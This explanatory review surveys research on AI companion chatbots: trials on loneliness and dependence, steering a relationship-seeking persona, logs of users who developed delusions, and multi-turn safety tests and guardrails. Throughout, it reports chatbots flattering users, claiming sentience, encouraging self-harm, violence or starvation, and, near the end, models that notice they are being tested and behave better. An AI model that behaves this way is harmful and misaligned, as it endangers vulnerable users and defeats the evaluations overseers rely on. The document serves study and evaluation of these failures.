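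The revised paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reports no significant effects of the assigned version or topic on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. This doesn't rule out an effect of persona, because most participants used the chatbot for little more than the required five minutes a day, and the two voices differed only in their instructions.

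On average, the participants finished the month less lonely but spent less time with other people. Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether the chatbot caused either change. In the week-long experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, people who used no chatbot became less lonely.

A few participants used ChatGPT far more than the trial required. The heaviest users became more emotionally dependent on it and saw less of other people. But heavy use was not randomly assigned, so this finding is a correlation, even though it comes from an experiment. People who were lonelier at the start also had more emotional conversations, which suggests that at least part of the correlation comes from loneliness affecting use. Fang says in AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions* that further research would need to establish the direction of cause.

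Phang and colleagues also ran automated classifiers on more than 3 million real ChatGPT conversations, looking for signs such as pet names, loneliness and requests for support. Even among the roughly 6,000 heavy users of Advanced Voice Mode they studied most closely, most people rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. In the top tenth, the signs appeared regularly, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of all conversations. An average over all users would therefore be a poor guide to the people with the most at stake.

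Most heavy users changed little over the three months of the analysis, although small groups became either more or less emotional in their conversations. The researchers couldn't tell whether ChatGPT or events in these people's lives had caused the changes. In 4,076 survey replies, heavy voice users were slightly more likely than others to call ChatGPT a friend, but most people in both groups did not.

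Following people for longer helps to establish whether chatbot use or loneliness came first. The psychologists Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 people every quarter for a year and linked higher chatbot use to greater loneliness, 404 Media reports. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained AI companionship to lower wellbeing through reduced contact with people. Neither result rules out that something else caused both changes. Moving to a new city, for example, may make someone lonelier and also lead them to talk to a chatbot more.

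In a study led by Yutong Zhang at Stanford, published in Nature Human Behaviour in August 2026, users who confided most in AI companions had the lowest wellbeing, particularly if they had few people to talk to. SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026) concludes that confiding in a chatbot works "in the wrong direction". But the same caution applies to Zhang's study, because people in serious trouble have more to confide and would report low wellbeing whatever the chatbot did.

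An experiment from November 2026 is the best evidence so far on the effect of use itself. Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 306 of 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI for two weeks. Compared with the 319 who carried on, those assigned to stop became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations and spent more time with people in person, but not more time working. The effect on loneliness is small, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. Participants knew which group they were in, which can influence how they report their feelings. The group assigned to stop also gave up AI for every purpose, so the improvement need not have come from losing a companion.

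### Steering a chatbot to seek a relationship

Fang and colleagues had compared two personalities written in words. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), a team at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, varied the strength of a persona in steps. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, they used activation steering on Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, multiplying a "relationship-seeking" direction by a strength λ (lambda). At λ = 1, the model was at its warmest, and its output included simulated emotion, disclosures about itself and claims of lived experience. At λ = −1, it was cold and formal, and at λ = 0 it was unchanged.

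In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% completed it. The researchers also randomly assigned emotional or political topics, and gave some versions a memory of earlier chats. A separate trial gave 1,506 people a single conversation and questioned them again a month later. The table compares the relationship-seeking versions (λ above 0) with the relationship-avoiding ones (λ below 0) in the main trial:

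| What participants reported | Difference (points on a 100-point scale) |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Reliance on the model | +2.7 |
| Wanting AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing the model as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |

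Attachment, engagement and demand for future companionship all peaked at λ = 0.5. The warmest version put some people off, perhaps because its emotional displays and stories about a life it hadn't lived seemed false. Commercial chatbots are already uncomfortably close to the λ = 0.5 peak. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and the median model from 2025 corresponded to λ = 0.28. This comparison is approximate because it relies on one model's judgement of replies to 100 test prompts.

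In the first session, people also rated the warm, relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the cold, relationship-avoiding ones, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points. They had come to find the warm models slightly less engaging and the cold ones more so. Sadness at the end of conversations increased in every group, and more steeply with the warm models. Most of this increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Participants also felt less understood as the month went on, particularly with the warm models.

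These changes did not improve wellbeing. After four weeks, users of warm and cold models differed by 0.00 standard deviations in emotional health (depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) and 0.04 in social health (loneliness and social connection). Neither difference was significant, and the confidence intervals exclude effects much larger than 0.05 standard deviations for emotional health and 0.1 for social health. Warm models raised people's mood by 2.5 points immediately after a conversation, but this effect shrank over the month.

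People who discussed emotional matters ended with slightly lower emotional health than people who discussed politics, a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people who had only one conversation, those who discussed politics seemed to have improved, while those who discussed emotions had not changed. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations may have replaced something better without doing direct harm. However, they did not randomly assign people between the two trials, so this comparison is weaker than the others.

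Kirk and colleagues call the pleasure of an experience "liking" and the desire to seek or continue it "wanting". For 23% of participants, liking fell over the month while wanting, measured by sadness at parting, rose. They treat this combination as a sign of developing dependency. About a quarter of people would show it if both trends were random noise, so the 23% is not alarming by itself.

The difference between groups is better evidence. The researchers express it as the number of people who must encounter something for one more person to show the pattern:

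number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (share with the pattern when exposed − share when not exposed)

The number was 23 for warm models compared with cold ones, a difference of about 4 percentage points. It was 11, or about 9 points, for people who had a warm model and emotional topics compared with those who had neither. Sadness at losing a chatbot falls well short of clinical addiction, and four weeks is too short to show whether the sadness lasts.

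Talking with a warm model for a month increased participants' agreement that AI really is conscious by 4.9 points, although most still rejected the idea. A single conversation had no such effect. Giving the model memory of earlier chats made little difference to most outcomes, even though people noticed it. Warm models without memory also seemed to remember people.

### A relational persona on a commercial platform

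Kirk and colleagues' trial couldn't show whether warmth makes people choose to talk more, because participants had agreed to chat every weekday. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment that measured this directly on Agnes AI, a commercial platform based in Singapore. The experiment covered 9,586 newly registered users over 18 days in December 2025. The platform randomly gave 4,865 of them a warm, empathetic "relational" persona and the rest a concise, neutral one. Only the system prompt differed. One of the researchers works for the company that runs the platform.

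Users with the relational persona started 8.1% more sessions, spent 10.6% more time in them and exchanged 24.2% more rounds of messages. But the average user exchanged only about 11 rounds over the whole period, so the persona added roughly two. Users also received 12.3% more files, such as images and slide decks, but the researchers could not tell whether those files met their needs.

To measure the range of requests, Li and colleagues sorted messages into tasks, socialising and seeking knowledge. They then calculated each user's entropy, a measure of how evenly the messages were spread:

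H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃) ÷ ln 3

Here p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the shares of the three types. Someone who only socialises scores 0, someone with eight social messages and two tasks scores 0.46, and an even mixture scores 1. The relational persona raised the average score by 5.8%, so people used the chatbot for a somewhat wider mixture of purposes.

In the first session, the effect depended on what the user had come for. The researchers classified this from the opening message, which users wrote before seeing either persona:

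| Purpose of the opening message | Rounds of messages | Range of requests | Files produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a task | No significant change | No significant change | No significant change |
| Socialising | +16.0% | +9.2% | No significant change |
| Seeking knowledge | +15.9% | No significant change | +18.7% |

People who came with a task, such as making a logo, left once it was done, whichever persona they used. People who came to socialise stayed longer and made more kinds of request. In later use, the relational persona increased the number of sessions that began with socialising by 49.4%, compared with 12.2% for sessions that began with a task. Its effects on the number of sessions and the range of requests also grew over the 18 days.

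The experiment is unusually good evidence that a persona can change how much people use a chatbot, because the participants were real customers who weren't paid to chat. It doesn't show whether the change was good for them, because Li and colleagues didn't measure loneliness, satisfaction or regret. The two extra rounds of conversation might have been helpful advice, or small talk that the user would gladly have skipped.

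### Chat logs from people who developed delusions

Trials with ordinary adults are unlikely to include many people who come to believe that their chatbot has awakened or that they have discovered faster-than-light travel. Evidence on such cases comes mainly from the people themselves. Moore and colleagues analysed the logs of 19 users, who had held 4,761 conversations with chatbots. Nine of the logs featured pseudoscientific theories, and nine featured discussions of AI sentience. Four users felt they had supernatural powers, three felt that someone was watching them, and one died by suicide.

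The chatbots described users or their ideas as having grand significance in 37.5% of their messages. One told a user that an idea was the kind that becomes "multi-billion-dollar IP". In 3.6% of messages, the chatbots told users that other people admired them or would. The chatbots often restated what the user had said, extended it and then called the result unique and important. This can make a delusion more elaborate, because the user gets back a better-developed version of their own idea and may take the improvement as confirmation.

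All 19 users expressed a bond with the chatbot, and in 18 logs the chatbot claimed feelings or otherwise presented itself as sentient. When a user expressed romantic interest, the odds that the chatbot would do the same within three messages were 7.4 times as high as usual, and the odds that it would claim or imply sentience were 3.9 times as high. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after romantic messages as after others. One user began by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of one of the characters. Evidently, a user may stop seeing a conversation as role-play even if it was labelled that way at the start.

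The chatbots often responded badly to users in danger. The researchers confirmed 69 messages in which users mentioned suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9%. They did worse with the 82 messages about violence towards others, encouraging it in 33.3% of cases and discouraging it in 16.7%. (One passage in the paper gives 17% for encouragement, which seems to be the figure for discouragement.)

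The rates for the full logs are less precise than their decimal places imply. The language model that labelled the messages agreed with the majority of human reviewers on 77.9% of a sample. The researchers also read every message it had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts, because of the sensitivity of those subjects, and rejected 51 of the 133 flagged for violent thoughts.

About 81% of the chats with a known model were with GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired from ChatGPT. But GPT-5 also produced sycophantic and delusional messages in these logs. *DelusionEval* (2026), a test built from 18 users' transcripts, found that more recent chatbots still showed such behaviour.

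"AI psychosis", the term newspapers often use for these cases, is not a diagnosis. Psychosis is a clinical condition that can include hallucinations, disorganised thought and difficulty functioning as well as delusions. Moore and colleagues had no medical assessments of their participants, so they write of "AI delusions", which names a symptom without implying a disorder. But a log can't establish that a belief is a delusion either. Psychiatrists define a delusion as a belief that is "not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence", and a log doesn't show whether the person would have dropped the belief after talking to a friend. Delusions about technology are not new. In 1919, a psychiatric paper described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was acting on them through invisible wires.

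The logs also can't be used to estimate how common such delusions are. Moore and colleagues found many of their participants through a support group and excluded logs without signs of delusion, so by design, every case in the sample involved delusion. Estimating a rate would require a comparison with the number of chatbot users who never develop delusions. OpenAI has published estimates of how many of its users show signs of distress, but it used a different method, so its estimates can't provide that comparison.

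Proving cause would be harder still. Someone entering a manic episode may sleep little, have grand ideas and send a chatbot thousands of messages, so the illness could produce the long conversations. The chatbot could also turn a passing idea into a conviction, and both could happen in the same person. Moore and colleagues cite a simulation by Chandra and colleagues in which a sycophantic chatbot drives even an ideally rational reasoner into a delusional spiral. The simulation makes it plausible that the chatbot contributed, but doesn't show how much it did in any of the 19 cases. A review of psychiatrists' notes found 38 patients who indicated that a chatbot might have harmed their mental health, which is also too little evidence to settle the question.

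None of this excuses the replies. A chatbot that encourages someone to hurt people has failed whether or not it caused the underlying delusion.

### Liking, use and wellbeing

A company might reasonably expect that if people enjoy a chatbot, they will use it more and be better off. The trials give reasons to doubt both steps. Enjoyment is a response to the conversation itself, whereas its effect on wellbeing also depends on what the person would otherwise have done:

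net effect = benefit of the conversation − benefit of what it replaced

Suppose Omar and Ruth each chat with a companion chatbot for half an hour one evening, and it lifts both their moods by 2 points. Omar would otherwise have watched television, which would have lifted his mood by 1 point. Ruth would have phoned her sister, which would have lifted hers by 5. Compared with what they would otherwise have done, Omar gains 1 point and Ruth loses 3. This may be why companions compared well with YouTube but badly with a fellow student, and why giving up AI left people slightly less lonely. The same persona could therefore help someone who has nobody to phone.

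People can also use a chatbot more without enjoying it, as they did when chatbots answered users' goodbyes with manipulative messages. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, participants became sadder about parting from the warm models while finding them less engaging. They also felt less understood over time. Attachment outlasts excitement in good marriages too, so that pattern isn't necessarily unhealthy, but people in those marriages usually come to feel better understood.

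Companies often train and select chatbots using ratings of single replies or short conversations, where warmth has its greatest advantage. Longer tests would only partly correct this bias. In the twentieth session, people still rated the warm models 4 points more engaging than the cold ones. A company that chose by ratings after a month of testing would therefore still have picked a warm model, with no measurable benefit to users' wellbeing.

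## 2025 to 2026: Tests for manipulation, dependence and delusion

A company can't learn from users' ratings whether its chatbot manipulates people, makes them dependent or supports their delusions, so it needs a different kind of test. In April 2025, OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were reporting results for several of these problems, and academic researchers had built their own tests.

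The simplest safety tests send a chatbot one message and score its reply. *TherapyProbe* (Chandra, Navneet and Zhang, 2026) shows how much these tests can miss. It tested three open mental-health chatbots that offered crisis resources in 85% to 92% of cases when a single message mentioned suicide outright. In longer conversations where a simulated patient only hinted at suicide, all three sometimes missed the danger. One simulated patient went from feeling down to seeing no point in continuing, and the chatbot's twelfth reply ended, "That exhaustion is valid." The replies shown in the paper sounded kind, but none suggested any help.

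### How a multi-turn test works

A multi-turn test usually needs three language models. The first plays the user, following a profile (age, job, mood, friends) and a scenario that builds pressure. The second is the chatbot under test, which receives the conversation and any character description, but not the purpose of the test. The third, the judge, scores the conversation.

Suppose the simulated user is Hannah, who is 34 and has just moved to a city where she knows nobody. Her companion is called Theo, and the test is whether he encourages her to cut herself off. Hannah mentions that she might skip dinner at her sister's, and Theo says a quiet evening sounds lovely. She complains that her sister always criticises her, and he answers that she deserves people who understand her. Then she asks whether to stop replying to her sister altogether, since Theo is all she needs. He tells her to stay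 with him, because he will always understand. A judge might score this as follows:

| Theo's reply | Sycophancy (0 to 3) | Pushback (0 to 3) | Verdict on the conversation so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves of a quiet evening | 0 | 0 | Safe |
| Says she deserves people who understand her | 1 | 0 | Safe |
| Tells her to stay with him | 3 | 0 | Unsafe |

Theo would have passed a single-message test. He scores 1.3 for sycophancy on a test that averages over replies, and he fails one that scores whole conversations. If he then suggested that Hannah ring her sister after all, his average would fall to 1.0 but the failure would stand. Averaging gives credit for recovering, which seems fair, but it can also hide the one reply that Hannah acts on.

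Some simulated users adapt to what the chatbot writes. In *SPINE* (2026), a simulated user defends a false belief for up to 25 turns, using tactics from a list of logical fallacies. In one conversation, the user claimed that traffic lights detect cars by weight. The chatbot correctly explained that they detect metal and maintained this through the ninth turn, but accepted the user's claim at the twelfth. *SPINE* classifies a wrong first answer as ignorance, to distinguish chatbots that never knew a fact from those that abandoned it.

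The simulated patients in *TherapyProbe* also have scores for distress and trust, which change after each reply. Software searches for the sequences of messages most likely to end badly. It found 67 distinct sequences that led to failure, compared with 29 when the patient's messages were chosen at random.

### The Replika audit

Juneja and Lomidze (2026), in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, tested a product that people use. They simulated nine users. Eight were a man and a woman with each of four conditions: depression, generalised anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and an eating disorder. The ninth was a man from the incel community, an online movement of men who resent women for rejecting them. A clinical psychologist chose the most suitable profiles from drafts by three language models. Gemini 2.5 Flash played the users, and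 a checking module sent back about a quarter of Gemini's draft messages for rewriting because they were out of character, off topic or disconnected from the conversation.

Replika offers researchers no direct access to its model, so software typed the messages into the app. Each user had a Replika boyfriend or girlfriend and spent the first 40 exchanges getting to know it, because these apps can treat a new account differently from an established one. Each user then went through nine scenarios of about 15 turns each. Four were specific to the user's condition, and five were the same for everyone, including one in which the user offered the companion their bank details. GPT-5 labelled each of Replika's 1,674 replies as harmful or harmless.

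Juneja and Lomidze give the share of harmful replies as 15.2%, although their breakdown by type of user adds up to 14.2%. Both figures include the small talk, and without it the share would be about 18%. The average matters less than the spread:

| Scenario | Harmful replies |
|---|---|
| Eating disorder: making up for having eaten | 62.5% |
| PTSD: drinking to cope | 56.2% |
| All users: risky sexual role-play | 48.6% |
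| Depression: withdrawing from other people | 46.9% |
| Incel: violent fantasy | 31.2% |
| Depression: active suicidal thoughts | 0% |
| Anxiety: all four specific scenarios | 0% |

The rates for particular conditions are based on about 32 replies per scenario, or 16 for the incel user, so small differences between them could easily be due to chance, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is much too large for that. Replika gave no harmful replies to active suicidal thoughts, but when a user with an eating disorder said they planned to eat nothing the next day, it answered, "I'll support you in sticking to your plan tomorrow, no matter what." As with the chatbots in *TherapyProbe*, good replies to an obvious emergency did not predict good replies in other scenarios.

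Replika was supportive or echoed the user in 90.9% of its replies. It refused or set a boundary in 23 replies, 18 of them to the incel user. Support was usually harmless, but when a user announced a dangerous plan, 71.8% of the supportive replies were harmful. This is consistent with Replika responding to the user's tone and giving too little weight to what the user is proposing.

Juneja and Lomidze tested the same users and scenarios on Character.AI, where 35.7% of replies were harmful. The pattern was similar, so the problem isn't unique to Replika.

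The reliability of these percentages depends on GPT-5, which judged the replies. Its safety labels matched the researchers' own in 86.8% of the 250 exchanges they checked. But if about 15% of those replies were harmful, a judge that labeled every reply harmless would match about 85% of the time, so the agreement rate is little evidence of how well GPT-5 identified the harmful ones. The published examples are more persuasive, since few people would defend the reply about the eating plan.

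### CompanionSafe and its guardrail

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CompanionSafe*, gave up the real apps in exchange for scale. They had language models play companions in 1,300 settings, each with its own user profile, matching character and scenario. The settings cover 13 kinds of harm, from encouraging self-harm to "relational" harms such as control and manipulation. Gemini 3.8 Flash played the users and knew which harmful behaviour to provoke. Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether the companion had produced it. The researchers ran every setting separately at one, three, five and seven turns, and computed

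failure rate at K turns = unsafe conversations of K turns ÷ completed conversations of K turns

These October 2026 results are the most current scores on any of the companion tests described here:

| Model playing the companion | Failure rate at 1 turn | Failure rate at 7 turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.2% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.5% | 8.1% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 3.7% | 9.6% |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 2.7% | 9.9% |
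| MiniMax-M3 | 2.6% | 18.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 9.0% | 32.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12.0% | 39.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.9% | 49.8% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 23.2% | 51.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.0% | 57.9% |

The average rate rose from 9.8% at one turn to 28.1% at seven, and Liao and colleagues conclude that risk grows with the length of the interaction. The risk per conversation does grow, but a longer conversation also gives the companion more chances to fail. Of the seven-turn conversations that failed, 16% did so at the first reply, about 20% at each of the next two, 14% at each of the two after that, and 8% at each of the last two. If companions got worse during a conversation, the later replies should account for more of the failures.

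The real transcripts in *DelusionEval* are better evidence that conversation length itself makes replies more harmful. Giving a model more of the earlier conversation substantially increased the rate of harmful replies. Those conversations ran far beyond seven turns, so the two results don't conflict.

The single failure rate also combines harms of very different severity. One of the 13 harms is "infidelity", in which a companion in an established relationship expresses love for somebody else. GPT-5.6 Luna failed in 27% of the infidelity settings, compared with 3.8% of all settings, so infidelity made up more than half of its failures. Infidelity might well hurt a user, but a companion that mentions an ex-boyfriend shouldn't count as much towards a safety score as one that explains how to hide self-harm.

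Liao and colleagues then used the failures to train a guardrail, a separate model that reads each reply and flags harmful ones. They turned every failed conversation into an unsafe example, which ran from the start through the first bad reply, and a safe example, which stopped at the reply before it. They fine-tuned Llama Guard 3, a small safety model from Meta, on 16,846 such examples and tested it on 857 others.

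The guardrail was right 73.5% of the time, compared with 46.7% for the original Llama Guard working from the same list of harms. The reported figures imply that the guardrail caught about 74% of harmful replies and wrongly flagged 27% of harmless ones. At these rates, if 20 of every 1,000 replies in a product were harmful, it would catch about 15 of them and also flag about 265 of the other 980, so only about one flag in 19 would be correct. The false alarm rate might be lower in ordinary chat, because the harmless examples in the test came from conversations that were about to go wrong.

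It did worse on real conversations. On 1,391 companion chats, it was right 73.5% of the time, compared with 69.8% for labeling every chat safe. It could help choose conversations for a person to review, but using it to block replies would annoy a lot of people.

### Where the tests disagree about warmth

Three earlier tests use different definitions of failure. DarkBench, which Kran and colleagues published in 2025, uses 660 single prompts to test for six manipulative design patterns. These include "user retention", in which the chatbot presents itself as the user's friend, and claims to have human feelings or experiences. INTIMA, by Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, uses 368 prompts based on posts by people with AI companions. It classifies replies as reinforcing companionship, maintaining a boundary, or neutral. The four models in its original 2025 results reinforced companionship more often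 than they maintained boundaries.

Spiral-Bench, by the AI researcher Sam Paech, tests for delusion. It runs 30 conversations of 20 turns with an impressionable simulated user, according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026). GPT-5 scores every reply on four protective behaviours, such as pushback and referring the user to help, and five risky ones, such as escalation and claims of consciousness. When the test came out in the summer of 2025, GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 scored above 86 points and DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 22.4, The Decoder reported. Newer models have since replaced all three.

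A companion's reply can pass one test and fail another. The table applies each test's definitions to two invented replies that a companion might give to a user who thinks of it as a partner:

| Test | "I love only you." | "I'm software, so this isn't a relationship." |
|---|---|---|
| DarkBench | Fails, for claiming feelings | Passes |
| INTIMA | Reinforces companionship | Maintains a boundary |
| Spiral-Bench | Might count as a claim of consciousness | Probably passes |
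| Replika audit | Harmful only if it supports something dangerous | Probably harmless |
| CompanionSafe | Passes on infidelity | Could fail for "disregard" |

Under CompanionSafe's rules, "disregard" includes dismissing the significance of the relationship, and ordinary in-character speech is exempt from the ban on false claims of sentience. These rules suit a companion app, whose users have asked for a partner and may be hurt by a cold one, while DarkBench suits a general assistant, whose users haven't asked for a partner. A developer who trained one model to do well on both would be training it to behave in contradictory ways, unless the model could tell which product it was in.

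The Replika audit partly avoids this problem by judging each reply against the message it answers. Its rules allow a reply that comforts someone after a bad day, but not the same reply to someone who plans to starve themselves. *FIGS* (2026) also aims to measure sycophancy over several turns without penalising empathy. Its judge first gives a sycophancy score and then checks the conversation against specific rules, which should make it easier to see whether a low mark came from agreeing with something false or merely from sounding kind.

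### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

OpenAI began testing for emotional reliance in October 2025, with a set of conversations created to check for replies that encourage unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's figures in *AI craziness mitigation efforts*, experts then compared replies in difficult mental-health conversations and found 39% fewer undesirable replies from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o.

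OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a harder set of tests, built from real conversations in which the company's existing models had not responded ideally. Astra matched or beat GPT-5.6 Sol in every safety category. In the separate tests for under-18s, it improved in all six categories, including emotional reliance, though the largest gains were in eating disorders and in age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges. Those tests have no separate category for role-play, although OpenAI trained both models to refuse romantic role-play with teenagers. Because the company chose cases that earlier models got wrong, the scores don't measure how often ordinary users get a bad reply.

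The tests have since become more like those of the academic researchers. In September OpenAI released MentalHealthBench, developed with more than 80 licensed mental-health experts. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) explains that most earlier evaluations focused on emergencies, the same gap that *TherapyProbe* exposed. The October card, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), includes this benchmark and another test with adversarial simulated users.

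Anthropic measures excessive coldness as well as flattery. It found that Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Reporting both is sensible, because a company can easily reduce sycophancy by making a model disagree with everyone. On user wellbeing, Anthropic found Opus 5 comparable to Opus 4.8. In the September card for Mythos 5.1, it reports multi-turn results about as good as those of Mythos 5, and says that safety instructions in its chat site's system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests. OpenAI ran its main set without such safeguards, so the two companies' results wouldn't be comparable even if both used the same conversations.

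Each company mostly compares its models with their predecessors, but CompanionSafe reports results for OpenAI and Google models on the same test. The average failure rate was 3.8% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 6.7% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. CompanionSafe did not test a Claude model as a companion.

### Pushy users, biased judges and models that notice

Those two averages depend heavily on which model plays the user. Liao and colleagues tried four models in that role, on 130 settings and three companions. The companions failed 5.1% of the time when GPT-4o mini played the user and 18.7% when Gemini 3.8 Flash did, and the researchers chose Gemini because it produced more failures. That is reasonable for finding faults, but it makes the results useless as estimates of what real people experience. The ranking also changed with the simulated user. Luna failed less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash when Gemini played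 the user (3.1% against 7.0%) and slightly more often when Luna did (6.9% against 6.2%). Each figure comes from about 130 conversations, so the reversal may be noise, which is a reason not to read much into small gaps between models.

Simulated users can also be milder than real ones, who have no safety filter. In CompanionSafe, Gemini's filter cut short 819 of the 52,000 conversations, and those were probably among the most extreme.

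Automated judges have their own biases. As a judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash found failures in 1.6% of the conversations in which it had also played the companion, while human reviewers found failures in 4.7%. It was less lenient with GPT-4o mini, reporting 36.7% against the reviewers' 44.2%. The first comparison is between about two failures and six, so it only hints at favouritism towards its own conversations. Claude Sonnet 5 agreed with the reviewers much more closely, so it became the judge.

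But when Liao and colleagues used the same Claude model as a guardrail, its verdicts matched those it had given as a judge only 72% of the time. As a judge, it was told which harm to look for in each conversation, but as a guardrail it was given the whole list of 13. High agreement between a judge and human reviewers may therefore depend on telling both which harm to look for.

Clinicians provide an imperfect check. Three practitioners who read 12 conversations from *TherapyProbe* agreed on whether there was cause for concern in 10 of them. They disagreed about subtle cases in which a chatbot's empathy had become mechanical. The software had already marked all 12 as failures, so the exercise couldn't show whether the practitioners would have cleared good conversations. In the Replika audit, the psychologist reviewed only the user profiles, and two researchers in computing and AI ethics defined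 what counted as a harmful reply.

Most tests reach a model through its API, the connection that software developers use, but the public uses an app with its own system prompt, memory and safeguards. This difference may matter more than any of the issues above. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* compared the API and the app in 56 conversations of 20 turns with GPT-4o and GPT-5. Two research assistants and GPT-5 graded every conversation, and the results differed widely between the API and the app. In the app, GPT-5 was less sycophantic and reinforced delusions less than GPT-4o. When the researchers repeated the API test two months later, the same model gave different results, so a score can go out of date even if no new model is announced.

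The tests are also short. Seven turns, or even 25, amount to one evening with a companion that somebody may keep for a year. Emotional reliance is partly a change in the person, and a simulated user can't become lonelier or stop phoning a sister. These tests can show that a chatbot encourages dependence, but finding out whether people become dependent takes trials like the month-long one by Kirk and colleagues.

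Finally, a model may notice that it is in a test and behave better than usual. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 mentioned this possibility significantly more often than earlier models. Partly for the same reason, OpenAI warns that finding no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that Astra is reliable. Test awareness makes failure rates too low, while pushy simulated users make them too high, and nobody knows the size of either error. Tests built from real users' messages, such as *DelusionEval* and OpenAI's harder set, should be more difficult to recognise, since real people ramble, misspell things and change the subject, which a model playing Hannah seldom does.

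## 2023 to 2026: Behaviour rules, character training and product limits

A test can show that a chatbot flatters people, but the company still has to decide how it should behave instead. OpenAI and Anthropic publish long documents describing the behaviour they want and train their models to follow them. Because the training doesn't always work, companies also restrict the product itself, for example by suggesting breaks or closing some features to children.

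### The Model Spec and Claude's constitution

OpenAI released its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, in May 2024. Early the next year it expanded the document to 63 pages and made customisability one of three core principles, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"*. The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) dealt more explicitly with users in distress. OpenAI wanted its models to support people's real-world relationships and to avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that might be linked to mental distress.

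The current version of the Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the rules around five values. The most relevant to emotional reliance is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI also retired much of its detailed style guidance. It still sets the outer boundaries, developers shape their products within them, and users direct the model within both.

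In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version similar to the old one in practice. He complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little help with difficult cases. Human agency raises such cases. If someone chooses to spend every evening with a chatbot, and it urges them to go out, it could be supporting their agency or overriding it.

Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues say they want people to return to Claude as they would to a trusted friend, because they gain something rather than out of compulsion. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, as when someone wants a piece of code but has no wish to learn programming. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should give it while showing that it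 cares about their other sources of support.

What users would endorse on reflection is a better standard than any engagement metric, but a model can only guess at it from the conversation. The guess is least reliable for users who hide how isolated they are.

Anthropic holds Claude to a stricter standard on flattery than most people hold each other to. Claude shouldn't tell even a white lie, such as claiming to love an unwanted gift, so it probably couldn't tell someone who had spilled coffee before a meeting that their colleagues respected them for carrying on, as GPT-5.1 did in OpenAI's demonstration.

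Companies that build on Claude may still give it another name and personality, such as "Aria from TechCorp", an example Askell and colleagues use. Aria may decline to reveal which model it runs on, but it must not claim to be human when someone sincerely asks, or directly deny being Claude. Askell and colleagues don't mention romance in their passages on such personas, so a company could apparently create an affectionate partner within those limits, subject to Anthropic's separate usage policy. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse romantic role-play with teenagers.

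Role-play doesn't count as lying under Anthropic's rules as long as it is clear to both sides that the character's words are not Claude's own views. A character in a story the user requested may therefore declare love. But one user in the logs that Moore and colleagues studied came to believe that a character from such a story was sentient. The exemption would lapse at that point, because the user would no longer know it was fiction. The rule handles this case correctly only if the model detects that the user's belief has changed.

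Neither company suggests that its models always follow the rules. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025. In tests covering the whole Spec, including tone and personality, OpenAI found that GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. These overall rates don't show how well each model avoided flattery.

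### Meta's internal guidelines

In August 2025, Reuters revealed Meta's *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, an internal document of more than 200 pages that defined which replies staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. It allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. It prohibited describing children under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

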